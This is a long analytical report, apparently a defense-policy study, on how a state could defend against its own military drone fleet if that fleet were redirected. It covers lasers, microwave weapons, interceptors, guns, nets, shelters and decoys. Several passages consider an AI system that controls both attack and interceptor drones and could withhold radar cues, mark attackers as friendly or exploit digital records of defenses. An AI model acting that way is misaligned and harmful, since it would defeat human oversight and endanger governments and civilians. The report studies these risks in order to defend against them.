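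Seven more lasers, including one carried by a drone, are due to compete at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Pentagon picked the seven teams from 13 proposals, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Invites Seven Industry Teams to Directed Energy Shoot-Off at Dugway* (2026). With no microwave weapons entered, the event won't provide new evidence about them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Advances 7 Laser Systems for December Counter-Drone Testing* reports that live firing should begin by mid-December 2026. There were no results by early December. The most useful results for judging how the lasers would handle a mass attack will be how long each took per drone and how many drones it faced at once.

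### What a shot really costs

Companies and officials often promote these weapons by citing the low price of a shot. The British figure for RapidDestroyer is 10 pence. The electricity for a laser shot is just as cheap. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a 50-kilowatt laser needs about 150 kilowatts of input power. At the same ratio, a 10-second shot from a 30-kilowatt laser uses a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents.

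Ross doubts that a weapon's cost per shot should leave out its purchase price. His example is a $6 million weapon that fires once a year, which nobody could honestly describe as costing 8 cents a shot. If it lasted five years, each shot would cost $1.2 million, not counting wages and repairs. At 1,000 shots a year, each would cost $1,200.

His objection is especially strong for a redirected fleet, which might attack only once. If a $6 million laser is used in only one battle and destroys seven drones, it costs about $860,000 per drone. That may still be a good price for protecting a parliament or a cabinet. But a government choosing between lasers and other defenses against such an attack should compare the price of the whole system with the number of drones it can stop in the first few minutes. The cheap electricity matters more in a country like Ukraine, where the same weapon might fire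 every night.

### What changes when the drones are friendly

Lasers and microwaves work without the fleet's current codes, so an attacker gains nothing against them by changing those codes. But the crews still have to decide to fire, and a laser's safety features could stop it from firing. In a March 2026 test at White Sands, New Mexico, a laser tracking a target shut itself off when an aircraft came within about 1 degree of its line of fire, according to DefenseScoop. At 2 miles, 1 degree is about 180 feet.

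This feature helped convince the Federal Aviation Administration that lasers could operate near passenger aircraft. It would also interrupt a laser's fire during an attack over a city with heavy helicopter and airliner traffic. If the military extended the feature to every drone marked as friendly, the laser might not fire at a redirected fleet at all.

A wide microwave beam has the opposite problem, because it can hit loyal equipment. As with jamming, this includes loyal drones of the same model, and the beam may also reach radios, vehicles and computers behind the target. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, told reporters that microwave weapons could be very effective against large numbers of drones, provided that their wide area of effect didn't cause more trouble than it prevented. Euro2day, a Greek news site, quotes him as saying that they suit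 desert bases, front lines and warships but not every situation. They are much harder to use in a government district with hospitals and telephone exchanges.

Leonidas's selective shot suggests that operators can limit the damage, but it spared one drone out of two, at an unstated spacing. That is weak evidence that a crew could spare loyal interceptor drones among many attackers. Keeping loyal drones out of the beam's path would be safer, but it requires agreeing on separate areas before an attack.

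Military drones may also be harder to disable than the quadcopters in the trials. Khalil and colleagues allow for hardened drones that withstand 10 to 100 times as much energy as vulnerable commercial ones. In free space, that would cut a microwave weapon's range from 1 kilometer to between 100 and 316 meters. A senior British officer quoted by Euro2day also said that shielded circuits are harder to disable.

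It is unclear how many American drones have such shielding. An FPV drone that sells for a few thousand dollars has little room for extra weight or cost, so many of the drones in the small case would probably be vulnerable. A larger, more expensive drone such as LUCAS can carry shielding more easily. As microwave weapons spread, every military will have a reason to harden its fleet against foreign ones, which will also make its own microwave defenses less effective against that fleet.

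The state can fire a microwave weapon at drones from its own stock in peacetime to learn the distance at which each model fails. Twenty FPV drones at $5,000 each would cost $100,000, far less than the weapon. The published trials instead used commercial-style quadcopters or drones meant to represent an enemy's. The military would have to keep the results secret, since an enemy would want them too, and repeat the tests whenever a manufacturer changed a drone's electronics.

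Microwaves could be much more useful to a state defending against its own drones, because it knows where they are kept. A weapon a few hundred meters from a depot could hit drones as they took off, while they were still close together. The field is five times as strong at 200 meters as at a kilometer, which would overcome some shielding. A closed metal launch box would protect the drones inside it well, so the weapon would have to fire as they came out. It would also need a crew who were ready to destroy their own army's drones and did not answer to the people launching them.

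## Judging interceptor drones, missiles and guns

Interceptor drones have a much longer combat record than lasers or microwave weapons. Ukraine flies thousands of them a month, and they can meet an attacker miles from its target, well beyond gun range. But they are drones themselves and belong to the same military as the fleet they would have to stop.

### How an interceptor reaches its target

An interception starts with a cue, a report of where the target is and where it is heading. The cue usually comes from radar. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, says crews can hardly engage anything without it (Romanenko, 2026, *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception*). The crew then launches the interceptor and steers it toward a point ahead of the target. For the last few hundred meters, either a pilot aims through the interceptor's camera, or software recognizes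 the target in the image and aims automatically.

An interceptor drone may explode beside its target, ram it or catch it in a net. According to ESD (2026), a defense magazine, the American Bumblebee quadcopter rams its target and carries no explosive, which makes it safer to use above people. Fortem's DroneHunter F700 fires a tethered net and can fly again.

Suppose a radar detects a drone 10 kilometers away, flying toward it at 160 kilometers an hour, and the crew next to the radar needs a minute to launch. An interceptor that flies at 300 kilometers an hour meets the drone about 57 seconds after launch, 4.8 kilometers out. If it misses and ends up a kilometer behind, it needs another 26 seconds to catch up, so it may get a second try. Against a jet-powered drone flying at 400 kilometers an hour, the same interceptor gets only one try, 1.4 kilometers out, because it is too slow to catch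 up after a miss.

If a redirected drone took off a mile away and arrived in a minute, the crew in this example would be launching its interceptor as the drone hit. Interceptors therefore work much better against long-range drones, or small ones stored some distance from their targets, than against an attack from inside the base.

### How missiles and guns differ

A missile does the same job faster and usually carries an explosive warhead. ESD reports that the U.S. Army's Coyote Block 2+, a small jet-powered interceptor that works much like a missile, has a range of 15 kilometers and flies at up to 595 kilometers an hour. Its proximity fuze senses when the target is near and sets off the warhead, so the interceptor doesn't need a direct hit.

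A missile's guidance determines how much work its crew has to do after firing. The shoulder-fired Stinger homes in on heat, so the soldier can pick another target once the missile has left the tube. However, small electric drones give off little heat. The APKWS rocket flies toward a laser spot that the crew must hold on the target until the rocket hits, so one laser can guide rockets to only one target at a time.

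Guns have to hit a moving target with a round that can't be steered. A bullet that averages 800 meters a second takes 1.25 seconds to travel a kilometer. In that time a drone flying at 100 miles an hour moves 56 meters, and if it turns, the bullet misses. A proximity fuze helps a great deal. If a drone is half a meter wide and a bursting round can destroy it from 2 meters away, the area the gunner can aim for is 64 times as large.

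Many guns can't fire bursting ammunition. Casey (2025), in *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, notes that the U.S. Army has none for the .50-caliber machine gun mounted on many of its vehicles. Ordinary bullets will destroy a small drone only if they hit it directly.

### What the published interception rates count

Ukraine publishes many interception rates, some for interceptor drones alone and others for all defenses combined, including fighter jets, missiles, guns and jamming. People often quote these rates as though they measured the same thing.

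The best figures for interceptor drones alone come from General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief. In Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*, he says interceptor drones made about 6,300 flights in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones of various types. That is roughly one kill for every four flights. Some interceptors presumably never found a target, so the success rate for those that did was probably higher.

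Syrskyi's figure means that interceptor drones destroyed over 70 percent of the Shaheds that defenders brought down around Kyiv that month. It does not count the Shaheds that got through. Across Ukraine, interceptors accounted for a smaller share, 30 percent of all drones destroyed, according to the Air Force figure in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). By April 30, the share had reached 50 percent in one raid, according to Ihnat.

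A third official figure is hard to use. Ukraine's security council, in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), claims a "mission success rate exceeding 60%" for interceptor drones but doesn't define a mission. If every flight counts as a mission, the figure conflicts with Syrskyi's numbers. The council may be counting only flights in which the crew found a target.

The only figures on the share of launched drones that defenders stop cover all defenses together. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October and that defenders destroyed 4,859, or 75 percent. They destroyed 89 percent of the propeller-driven drones and 66 percent of the jets. In the last full week of November, they destroyed 77 percent of 1,126 jets, according to UA.News, and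 stopped 91 percent of the other drones. The 91 percent figure includes decoys as well as armed drones.

The American LUCAS is a copy of the propeller-driven Shahed, so 89 percent is the best available starting estimate of the share of redirected LUCAS drones a good defense could stop, but it is probably too high. The October figures imply that only about 80 propeller-driven drones a day attacked Ukraine, and most had to cross a long stretch of defended country, so several crews had a chance to stop each one. In the small case, by contrast, 500 drones launch within an hour from the defender's own territory.

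### Why small drones need separate figures

Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov made the largest claim for interceptors, but it is easy to misread. He said they downed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026). That is over 20 times Syrskyi's total for February.

The number of flights rose much less. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports an increase of nearly 55 percent from February to March. If that increase is from Syrskyi's figure of 6,300, interceptors made about 9,800 flights in March and can't have destroyed 33,000 drones, because few if any can destroy more than one per flight. Fedorov's count must then be much broader, and it probably includes the small drones that soldiers destroy at the front. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot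 down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) credits "interceptor systems", which could also include weapons other than drones.

Small drones dominate other Ukrainian totals too. *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August* (Vivdych, 2026) counts only copters, most of them far smaller than a Shahed. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 4,657 Shaheds and, separately, more than 48,000 "tactical-level" drones that Ukraine "neutralized", a word that may include jamming.

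None of these totals comes with the number of small drones that Russia launched, so we can't use them to estimate what share of small drones interceptors would stop. This is a serious gap because most of the drones in a redirected American fleet would be small FPV drones. The Ukrainian evidence does show that soldiers can destroy small drones in very large numbers when tens of thousands of people are on alert along a front line.

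### What happened when Russia's drones got faster

Ukraine's interceptors were built for slow targets. In 2024 the government asked companies for drones that could catch targets flying at up to 150 kilometers an hour and at altitudes up to 1,500 meters, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). Russia responded with jet drones, launching about 350 in June 2026 and about 2,800 in August, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia surprises Ukraine with jet drones*, which summarizes reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian. Some could reach 600 kilometers an hour and an altitude of 10 kilometers. Defenders were stopping only 50 to 60 percent of the jets, compared with over 90 percent of the older drones.

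Mukhina (2026) reports in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* that the faster interceptors eight Ukrainian companies had called ready the previous winter were not. By late November the interception rate had recovered to 77 percent, only partly because of interceptor drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* describes a significant role for F-16s and other fighters.

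A state facing its own fleet knows its drones' speeds in advance and can buy interceptors to match, but it has to buy faster interceptors whenever it buys a faster drone. Ukraine took half a year to scale up production of interceptors against the older Shaheds, according to the head of its defense-technology agency, cited in UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones*. If the U.S. military bought thousands of jet-powered attack drones first and the interceptors a year later, its defenses against them would be weak for that year.

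### What an interception costs

Defence24 gives the price of an ordinary Ukrainian interceptor. The other prices come from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026).

| Weapon | Price of one shot |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor for slow drones | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| New Ukrainian interceptor for jet drones (target price) | $20,000 to $25,000 |
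| APKWS laser-guided rocket | about $35,000 |
| Stinger missile | several hundred thousand dollars |
| AIM-9X missile | about $500,000 |

At one kill for every four flights, the cheapest interceptors cost $4,000 to $8,000 per drone destroyed, assuming none return. Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* (2025) reports that a beginner might use ten interceptors on one target.

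An interceptor at this price is good value against a Shahed, which Libertad Digital prices at about $70,000, but not against an FPV drone that costs $2,300 to $5,000. The difference hardly matters in a single attack, but the price limits how many interceptors a military will buy and keep ready at hundreds of sites for an attack that may never come.

### What the United States has bought

In May 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave Perennial Autonomy a three-year contract worth up to $500 million, which DroneXL (2026) calls the largest single counter-drone deal the American military has signed. Perennial, owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Merops interceptor. DefenseScoop reports that Merops has brought down thousands of Russian one-way attack drones in Ukraine over two years.

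The $500 million is a ceiling on what the military may order, and the official notice, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), gives no quantities or unit prices. At a hypothetical $15,000 each, the whole sum would buy about 33,000 interceptors, but some of it will go to the Hornet, a midrange strike drone that the contract also covers. The money comes from a $750 million fund that Congress gave the task force, according to *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract* (Office of Senator Wicker).

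Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. This delivery is harder to interpret because ExecutiveGov reports that the systems were meant for layered defenses but gives no breakdown by type. They were part of a $782 million effort that also included attack drones and vessels. If that sum paid for everything, the counter-drone systems cost less than $33,000 each on average, which is a clue to their type.

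The Congressional Budget Office puts the equipment for one base at $74 million, so the 24,000 systems can't be complete defenses with their own radars. Most must be cheap items, such as single interceptors and handheld jammers, and one interceptor that destroys itself may well count as a "system". The 24,000 systems are also thousands of miles from any American city.

Ten contracts that the task force signed in September 2026 are more relevant to defense at home. They have a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion and are for Domestic Shield, a program to protect priority military sites in the United States. This ceiling, too, is a limit on future orders, and the program does not cover ordinary towns.

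### How many shots one site has

In an attack that lasts an hour or less, a site can use only the interceptors it already has, and only as fast as its crews can guide them:

*shots = min(S, G × T / c)*

Here *S* is the number of interceptors ready to launch, *G* is the number the site can guide at once, *T* is the length of the attack and *c* is the time each flight takes.

The Budget Office's model base has four interceptor systems. If each held 15 interceptors, as many as the German GARMR vehicle carries, the base would have 60 ready. The Avenger, the U.S. Army's older air-defense vehicle, carries only eight Stingers. Suppose the base also has eight pilots, who each guide one interceptor at a time on four-minute flights. In an hour-long attack, they would have time for 120 flights but only 60 interceptors to launch. In a four-minute attack, they could launch only eight. At one kill for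 every four shots, they would destroy 15 drones in the long attack and two in the short one.

Software could guide many more interceptors at once. In a test Fortem announced in February 2026, one control system directed five F700s against five drones with no human involvement. The company ran the test itself and the targets flew preset routes, so it's only modest evidence of what would happen against 50 drones arriving together.

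For now, people are the main constraint in Ukraine. The country produced 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to its security council, and Fedorov said in April 2026 that factories could make two to three times as many as the armed forces needed. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the Air Force's interceptor units, called staffing the biggest challenge. In April, a colleague disclosed that 66 of the more than 300 Air Force crews had each downed over ten Shaheds, while 170 had downed none. Ihnat replied that many of the crews were still training or waiting for equipment. That is a fair defense of the crews, but a government that bought interceptors and left them in storage would also have no crews ready to use them when an attack came.

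Resupply would come too late for a short attack. A truck from a depot 100 kilometers away would take well over an hour to load, drive and unload. The U.S. Northern Command's portable counter-drone kits, which include boxes of Anvil interceptors, reach a base by cargo plane within 24 hours. They could help against a second wave if the runway were still usable and the plane's crew took orders from the loyal side.

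### When the interceptors belong to the fleet

Everything so far assumes that the defenders control the interceptors. They may not, because the interceptors have much in common with the attacking drones. Cherevashenko says the system that controls Ukraine's interceptors is now part of the national air-defense system. The American task force wants the same. Scher says Perennial's drones target autonomously and fit into existing command systems, although a person still decides whether to use lethal force.

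The Pentagon also buys both kinds of drone through one office, whose manager has overseen nearly all of its drone and counter-drone programs since July 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the office relies on modular software baselines, or standard blocks of code. If an attack drone and an interceptor share a block, a flaw in it could expose both. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that planners had counted separately, or turns them against their owner.

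An attacker who controlled the interceptors could send them against loyal forces' helicopters and surveillance drones, or against people on the ground. But they would add little to the damage from the attack drones, because most interceptors carry little or no explosive and fly only short distances.

Keeping the interceptors idle would be easier and probably more harmful. The attacker could withhold the radar cue, mark the attacking drones as friendly or keep the launch boxes shut. Any one of these might be enough, and the crew might not notice until it tried to launch. Loyal commanders could also do the same damage by grounding every drone.

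Ukraine faced a mild version of this problem in October 2026, when a Starlink speed limit forced crews who steered interceptors through the network to fly them more slowly. Officials said the interceptors could no longer reliably catch Russian jets.

The risk depends on who redirected the fleet. An intruder who found a flaw in one model of attack drone might have no access to another company's interceptors, which would then work as designed. A commander leading a coup could order the interceptor crews to stand down. If an AI system managed both fleets and also produced the cues, it would not need to give that order.

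More autonomous interceptors might be harder to take over, since an attacker can't send orders to a drone that has no radio. In *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026) built a small group of defending drones that work without radio. They circle a vehicle and surround any other drone that comes near. If it enters an inner zone around the vehicle, they close in and collide with it.

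The inner zone applies to any intruding drone, whatever its credentials, like closed airspace around a building. But the experiment was tiny, with three palm-sized quadcopters defending a slow robot car against one attacker. A camera system around the room supplied position data that real drones would have to gather with their own sensors. Silveria and colleagues also assumed that each drone could see in every direction with nothing in the way. Cutting the radio protects a drone only in flight, because somebody still has to load its software and an attacker could tamper with that software beforehand.

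### Guns and interceptors under local control

A simpler answer is to keep some weapons off the network. Machine guns don't depend on a server, and neither do interceptors that a soldier launches by hand and flies over a direct radio link. An attacker who took over the whole command-and-control network could still deceive the crews, but couldn't redirect their weapons or switch them off. These weapons are therefore the most dependable part of this layer against a redirected fleet. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which carry machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles in trucks, show that such weapons work, and the missiles have brought down jets.

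Guns have a much shorter range than missiles or interceptor drones. If a machine gun is effective out to about a kilometer, a drone flying at 100 miles an hour crosses that distance in 22 seconds. At 500 rounds a minute, a 100-round belt lasts 12 seconds, so the gunner may have to reload during the only chance to fire.

Machine-gun crews are also limited in how quickly they can shoot down drones. Casey, an American major, writes that unskilled crews would have no measurable chance against a swarm, and that even very good ones would struggle with dozens of drones at once. Several guns firing together would do better, but their crews have to agree on who shoots at what, and typing a single report into the Army's current battlefield computers takes minutes.

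Casey proposes automating the guns already mounted on army vehicles and connecting them, so that each one shares its targets with the others and can fire by itself while a soldier supervises. This is a sensible plan against an enemy, but against a redirected fleet it would remove the gun's main advantage, because whoever controlled the network could make the guns ignore the attackers or fire on something else. A compromise would be a turret that aims with its own camera and computer and has no outside connection. It would react faster than a person but could not share targets with other turrets.

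Early evidence suggests that gun turrets work against drones, but there is little of it. The Ukrainian defense ministry says turrets brought down dozens of Russian drones over Kyiv in a month. It also credits turrets in a private air-defense project with more than 60 targets, but Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, notes that the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all the private teams.

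Hand-launched interceptors reach farther than guns but depend on early warning. Without radar, a crew using a camera has at most 72 seconds before a drone flying at 100 miles an hour arrives. If the crew takes a minute to launch, the interceptor has at most 12 seconds to reach its target. The crew therefore needs its own small radar, connected by cable to its own screen and to nothing else. It also needs a stock of interceptors whose software was checked before delivery and never updates over the air.

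These crews would need a lot of practice, since an isolated crew has no neighbor to stop the drones it misses. A peacetime army has no Shaheds to train on, but it has plenty of its own drones. If crews regularly flew interceptors against unarmed FPV and LUCAS drones, they would learn to hit the models that a redirected fleet would use, and the army could measure the interception rate for small drones, which is missing from the Ukrainian figures.

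## Judging nets, shelters, dispersal and concealment

A net over a doorway works with nobody there, while an isolated gun crew still has to see a drone, decide that it is hostile and hit it. Passive protection also has to deal with every drone that gets past the active defenses, and even good units let some through. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CNAS Report Calls for Urgent Investment in Counter-Drone Defenses*, one American infantry brigade downed nearly 80 percent of the drones that came at it. The article presents this as a success, although about one in five drones got past.

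### Netted roads and cages

Ukraine has more experience with nets than almost anyone. Crews stretch nets, often old fishing or farm nets donated by allies, over wooden or metal poles beside a road to make a tunnel that can run for kilometers (tportal's *Ukrajinska zaštita od dronova*). Oleksandr Hanzha, head of the Dnipropetrovsk region's military administration, says in Censor.NET's *Anti-drone protection* that an FPV drone caught in the net doesn't explode; its propellers tangle, or it veers away. If one does explode, its fragments thin out with the square of the distance, so 7 meters below the blast they are about a fiftieth as dense as at 1 meter.

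By November 2026 Ukraine had protected more than 2,200 kilometers of road with netting in about a year and a half (UNN's *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed*). The Ministry of Defence had planned to protect another 4,000 kilometers by the end of 2026 (*Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*), but crews had completed only about 1,640 kilometers of that by the end of October (UA.News' *Anti-drone nets have already been installed along more than 1,640 km*).

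The ministry announced an additional 1.6 billion hryvnias (about $37 million) for nets. Spread over 4,000 kilometers, that is less than $10,000 a kilometer. The actual cost is probably higher, because this figure leaves out earlier budgets and donated nets. Upkeep also adds to the cost. In February, crews restored 55 kilometers of netting while adding 125.

Nets fail when repeated hits open holes. A drone can then fly in, land inside the netted tunnel and wait for a vehicle, as tportal describes. Heavy drones would also tear through nets. A 3-kilogram FPV drone at 60 miles an hour carries about 1,100 joules of energy, while a 200-kilogram Shahed at 115 miles an hour carries over 200 times as much.

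None of these figures gives the share of drones that nets stop. The best evidence that nets work is indirect, in that an army short of money and labor keeps building them.

Mesh or rigid covers, which cost up to $400,000, protect buildings much as nets protect roads. According to the Congressional Budget Office, they suit a hangar or a bunker but not a whole neighborhood, and bad weather can damage them. A swarm can also breach them. If four drones can tear a hole in the mesh over a ministry's communications room, the attacker loses four drones to the mesh whether 5 or 50 more follow. The remaining drones still have to find the hole, which a pilot can do through the camera but a drone flying to stored coordinates probably can't.

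Putting one such cover at each of the 1,000 sites in the national case would cost up to $400 million, about as much as the office's full active defense for five bases, but would protect only one small part of each site.

### What Operation Spider's Web showed about parked aircraft

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones launched from trucks. Until then Russia had left its bombers essentially unprotected on their airfields, even during maintenance, according to TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers*.

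The security service says it hit 41 aircraft and did more than $7 billion in damage (Censor.NET's *Anniversary of the "Spider’s Web" special operation*). American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed (Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Russia admits 11 losses, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb to destroy billions of dollars*. Janes published radar images of a single base that show five destroyed aircraft, four of them bombers. The lower estimates are more believable because they roughly agree despite coming from governments with different interests.

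According to American figures, one drone in six hit an aircraft and one in twelve destroyed one. The German military estimated that the strike damaged about 10 percent of Russia's strategic bombers (StratNews Global, *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia’s Strategic Bombers*). The strike used less than a quarter as many drones as the small case.

Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, compares about $35,000 worth of drones, at $300 each, with Ukraine's own claim of $7 billion in damage. The comparison omits the trucks and a year and a half of secret preparation. But a redirected fleet wouldn't need the trucks or the smuggling if its drones were already stored on the base.

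American aircraft have also been exposed. In March 2026 an Iranian missile and drone attack destroyed an E-3 radar plane on the ground in Saudi Arabia and damaged several refueling aircraft, according to the Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower research group.

### Hardened shelters

Russia responded to Ukraine's drone strikes by building concrete shelters at its airbases. Satellite images from July 2025 showed 10 earth-covered bunkers, 12 bare concrete shelters and 8 hangar-like buildings at the Khalino base near Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases After Ukraine's 'Spider's Web' Drone Strikes* (2025). Kikot (2025), in *Russia begins construction of aircraft shelters at airbases near the Ukrainian border*, cites a British description of shelters with domed roofs and blast-resistant doors.

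A shelter like this should stop any FPV drone, and it keeps one burning aircraft from setting fire to the next. Assuming each shelter costs $5 million, shelters for 100 aircraft would cost $500 million, about as much as half a dozen new fighters.

But Russia still loses parked aircraft. Militarnyi's *Biggest Losses Since Operation Spiderweb* (2026) counts at least 11 aircraft and 2 helicopters lost in October 2026, the most in any month since June 2025. They include two Su-34 bombers that a missile strike destroyed at Marinovka airfield. The strike shows that a building program can run for more than a year and still leave plenty of targets. It doesn't show how well shelters protect against drones, because a missile carries far more explosive and the aircraft may have been outside.

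Heavy weapons can also break the shelters. Precision munitions struck hardened hangars at Iran's Konarak base in 2026, according to The Public's Radio's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war*. A redirected fleet of small drones carries nothing that powerful, so it is more likely to succeed by flying through an open door or hitting an aircraft that has been brought out to fly. Some of the Russian bombers in June 2025 were being readied for missions, so they might have been outside even if they had had shelters.

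### Underground sites

No drone that counter-drone programs deal with can reach a deep bunker. *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (Moore, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States used twelve 30,000-pound bombs to attack Fordow, an Iranian uranium plant dug into a mountain. A Shahed's warhead weighs about 100 pounds, and a thousand of them wouldn't do the same damage, because each would explode at the surface.

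Drones can still damage a bunker's entrances, air intakes, antennas and power lines. If they cut the communications, a cabinet inside is safe but can't govern. People also have to reach the bunker before the attack, and a new one takes years to build. Most governments would have to rely on basements, underground garages and metro stations.

### Dispersal, concealment and decoys

Dispersal means spreading people or equipment over many places so that one attack can't destroy them all. *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine's strikes have forced Russia to relocate its strategic bombers. Each new site needs guards, fuel, mechanics and its own active defenses, since a laser shared by ten aircraft at one base can't protect them all once they are spread over ten airfields.

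Concealment is cheap. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, shows tents over a data center's backup generators and recommends screens, visual clutter and decoys. These measures can confuse a pilot looking through a camera, but they do nothing against a drone already loaded with a building's coordinates, and a government can't keep the location of a building like its parliament secret.

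Decoys make an attacker waste drones. If 30 good decoys stand among 10 real aircraft, 20 drones that each pick a different target at random will destroy 5 real aircraft on average. Decoys that are easy to spot are much less useful. Russia painted pictures of bombers on the ground at its Engels base, and TWZ could tell from a commercial satellite photograph that they weren't real.

The guide also advises patrolling well beyond the fence to find people with handheld controllers. That could help against a criminal flying a drone from a parking lot, but not against drones that software launches from an army depot.

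### Why commanders matter less to a net

Passive protection has a clear advantage against a redirected fleet because it keeps working even if an intruder controls every radar and launcher in the country. Nets and concrete roofs have no software to corrupt and need no order to work. A net also stops a drone without identifying it, so valid credentials don't help the drone get through.

Someone in authority could order crews to take down the nets or lock the shelters, but that takes hours of physical work in plain view, and the crews might ask why. By contrast, falsely marking a drone as friendly on a radar screen takes seconds and can go unnoticed.

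A shelter may still depend on a network to run its motorized doors and ventilation. People also need a warning to reach it in time, and the attackers may control the sirens and phone alerts. Doors that open by hand and a siren that the building's guard can sound would remove much of this dependence.

### What the attacker may already know

The argument has a gap, because a state keeps records of its own defenses. Its computers may hold the location of every shelter, the thickness of the roofs, the dispersal plans and the list of decoys. Ukraine's fortification strategy through 2028 calls for recording facilities digitally, according to Fakti.bg's *The Distance from Kyiv to Paris*. Digital records make repairs and planning easier, but they also put the information in one place, where an intruder could copy it or an AI system could use it.

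The loss is greatest for decoys and concealment. In the earlier example, an attacker with the list would send two drones at each of the 10 real aircraft and ignore the decoys. If every drone hit, all 10 would be destroyed instead of 5. Secret dispersal sites also become ordinary targets once the plan leaks, though the attacker still has to send drones to each one.

Records of a site's layout and routines can defeat hiding places, but physical barriers lose much less of their value, because a bunker's roof is just as strong when the attacker knows where it is. The attacker can still use the records to avoid a covered hangar and hit the uncovered fuel tank beside it, or to wait for the time when the doors usually open.

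Officers leading a coup may have helped write the dispersal plans, but loyal units could recover some secrecy by choosing their sites by lot on the day and keeping the list on paper. Loyal headquarters can't easily supply or command units it can't find, however. The method also fails if the attackers have surveillance drones overhead or can track the soldiers' phones, though an intruder who has taken over only one model of attack drone may be able to do neither.

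### What can realistically be covered

Military equipment is the easiest to protect, because most of it already sits on guarded land and is worth far more than its shelter. A wealthy state could cover most of its important aircraft, radars and command posts within a few years. It should be more cautious about putting its attack drones in hardened buildings, because if someone redirects the drones, the buildings will protect them from loyal forces.

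Government officials are easier to protect than their offices. A few hundred ministers, legislators, judges and other officials can move into several basements with independent communications. Ministries are large, well-known buildings with many windows. Nets and screens could cover their entrances and generators, but the buildings would still take damage.

Nets can't cover every street. Ukraine covers roads near the front, where drones hunt vehicles within 15 to 30 kilometers of the line (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road*). A redirected fleet has no front line, so any road within reach of a depot might need a net. A state would have to choose a few routes, as Ukraine did in March 2026 when it planned to cover about 600 kilometers of road needed for supplies and medical evacuation (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 kilometers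 of front-line roads*).

Power and water systems can be partly covered. Transformers, pumps and control rooms are small enough, and UA.News reports that a program to protect key facilities in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region with nets, concrete and baskets of earth is more than 80 percent ready. At $400,000 each, light covers for 200 critical transformers would cost $80 million. JIATF 401 notes that reservoirs and water treatment sites are often too large to enclose. A few kilograms of explosive do little damage to a reservoir, so the money is better spent on protecting the pumps.

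### What taking cover would buy

Ordinary buildings already offer people some protection. Suppose 100 drones get past the defenses and reach a government district, and each would hurt three people on average if everyone were exposed, but only 0.3 if everyone were in a basement or an inner room. The drones would hurt 300 people if nobody were under cover, 165 if half were, and 57 if 90 percent were.

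These are assumptions, not measurements, and the benefit would be smaller if pilots chased whoever was still outside. Warning time matters most. A person walking briskly covers about 90 meters in the 60 seconds before a nearby drone arrives, which is enough to reach the basement of their own building but probably not a metro station. Two hours' warning of a long-range drone would be enough to reach either.

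### How long an attack could last

A shelter only has to hold for as long as drones keep attacking. The Mitchell Institute gives small commercial quadcopters a range of 5 to 15 kilometers at 50 kilometers an hour, which works out to 6 to 18 minutes of flight. Its figures for Shahed-type drones imply 2 to 10 hours or more. After that, a reusable drone has to land and rearm. The table shows how the length of an attack depends on the fleet and on how the attacker uses it.

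| Fleet | Assumptions | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500 one-way FPV drones | all launch within an hour and strike at once | just over 1 hour |
| 500 one-way FPV drones that land and wait | half of each battery goes on waiting | about 8.5 hours |
| 500 reusable bombers | 1,000 charged batteries, 3,000 bombs, chargers for 250 batteries an hour | about 9 hours |
| 10,000 long-range drones | 150 launches a day | about 67 days |

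Drones can prolong an attack by landing and waiting, because they use little power on the ground. If a drone's battery holds 150 watt-hours and its camera and radio draw 10 watts, half the battery lasts seven and a half hours. People who leave their shelters after the first hour could walk into a second attack. Loyal soldiers would have to search streets and rooftops before anyone sounded the all-clear.

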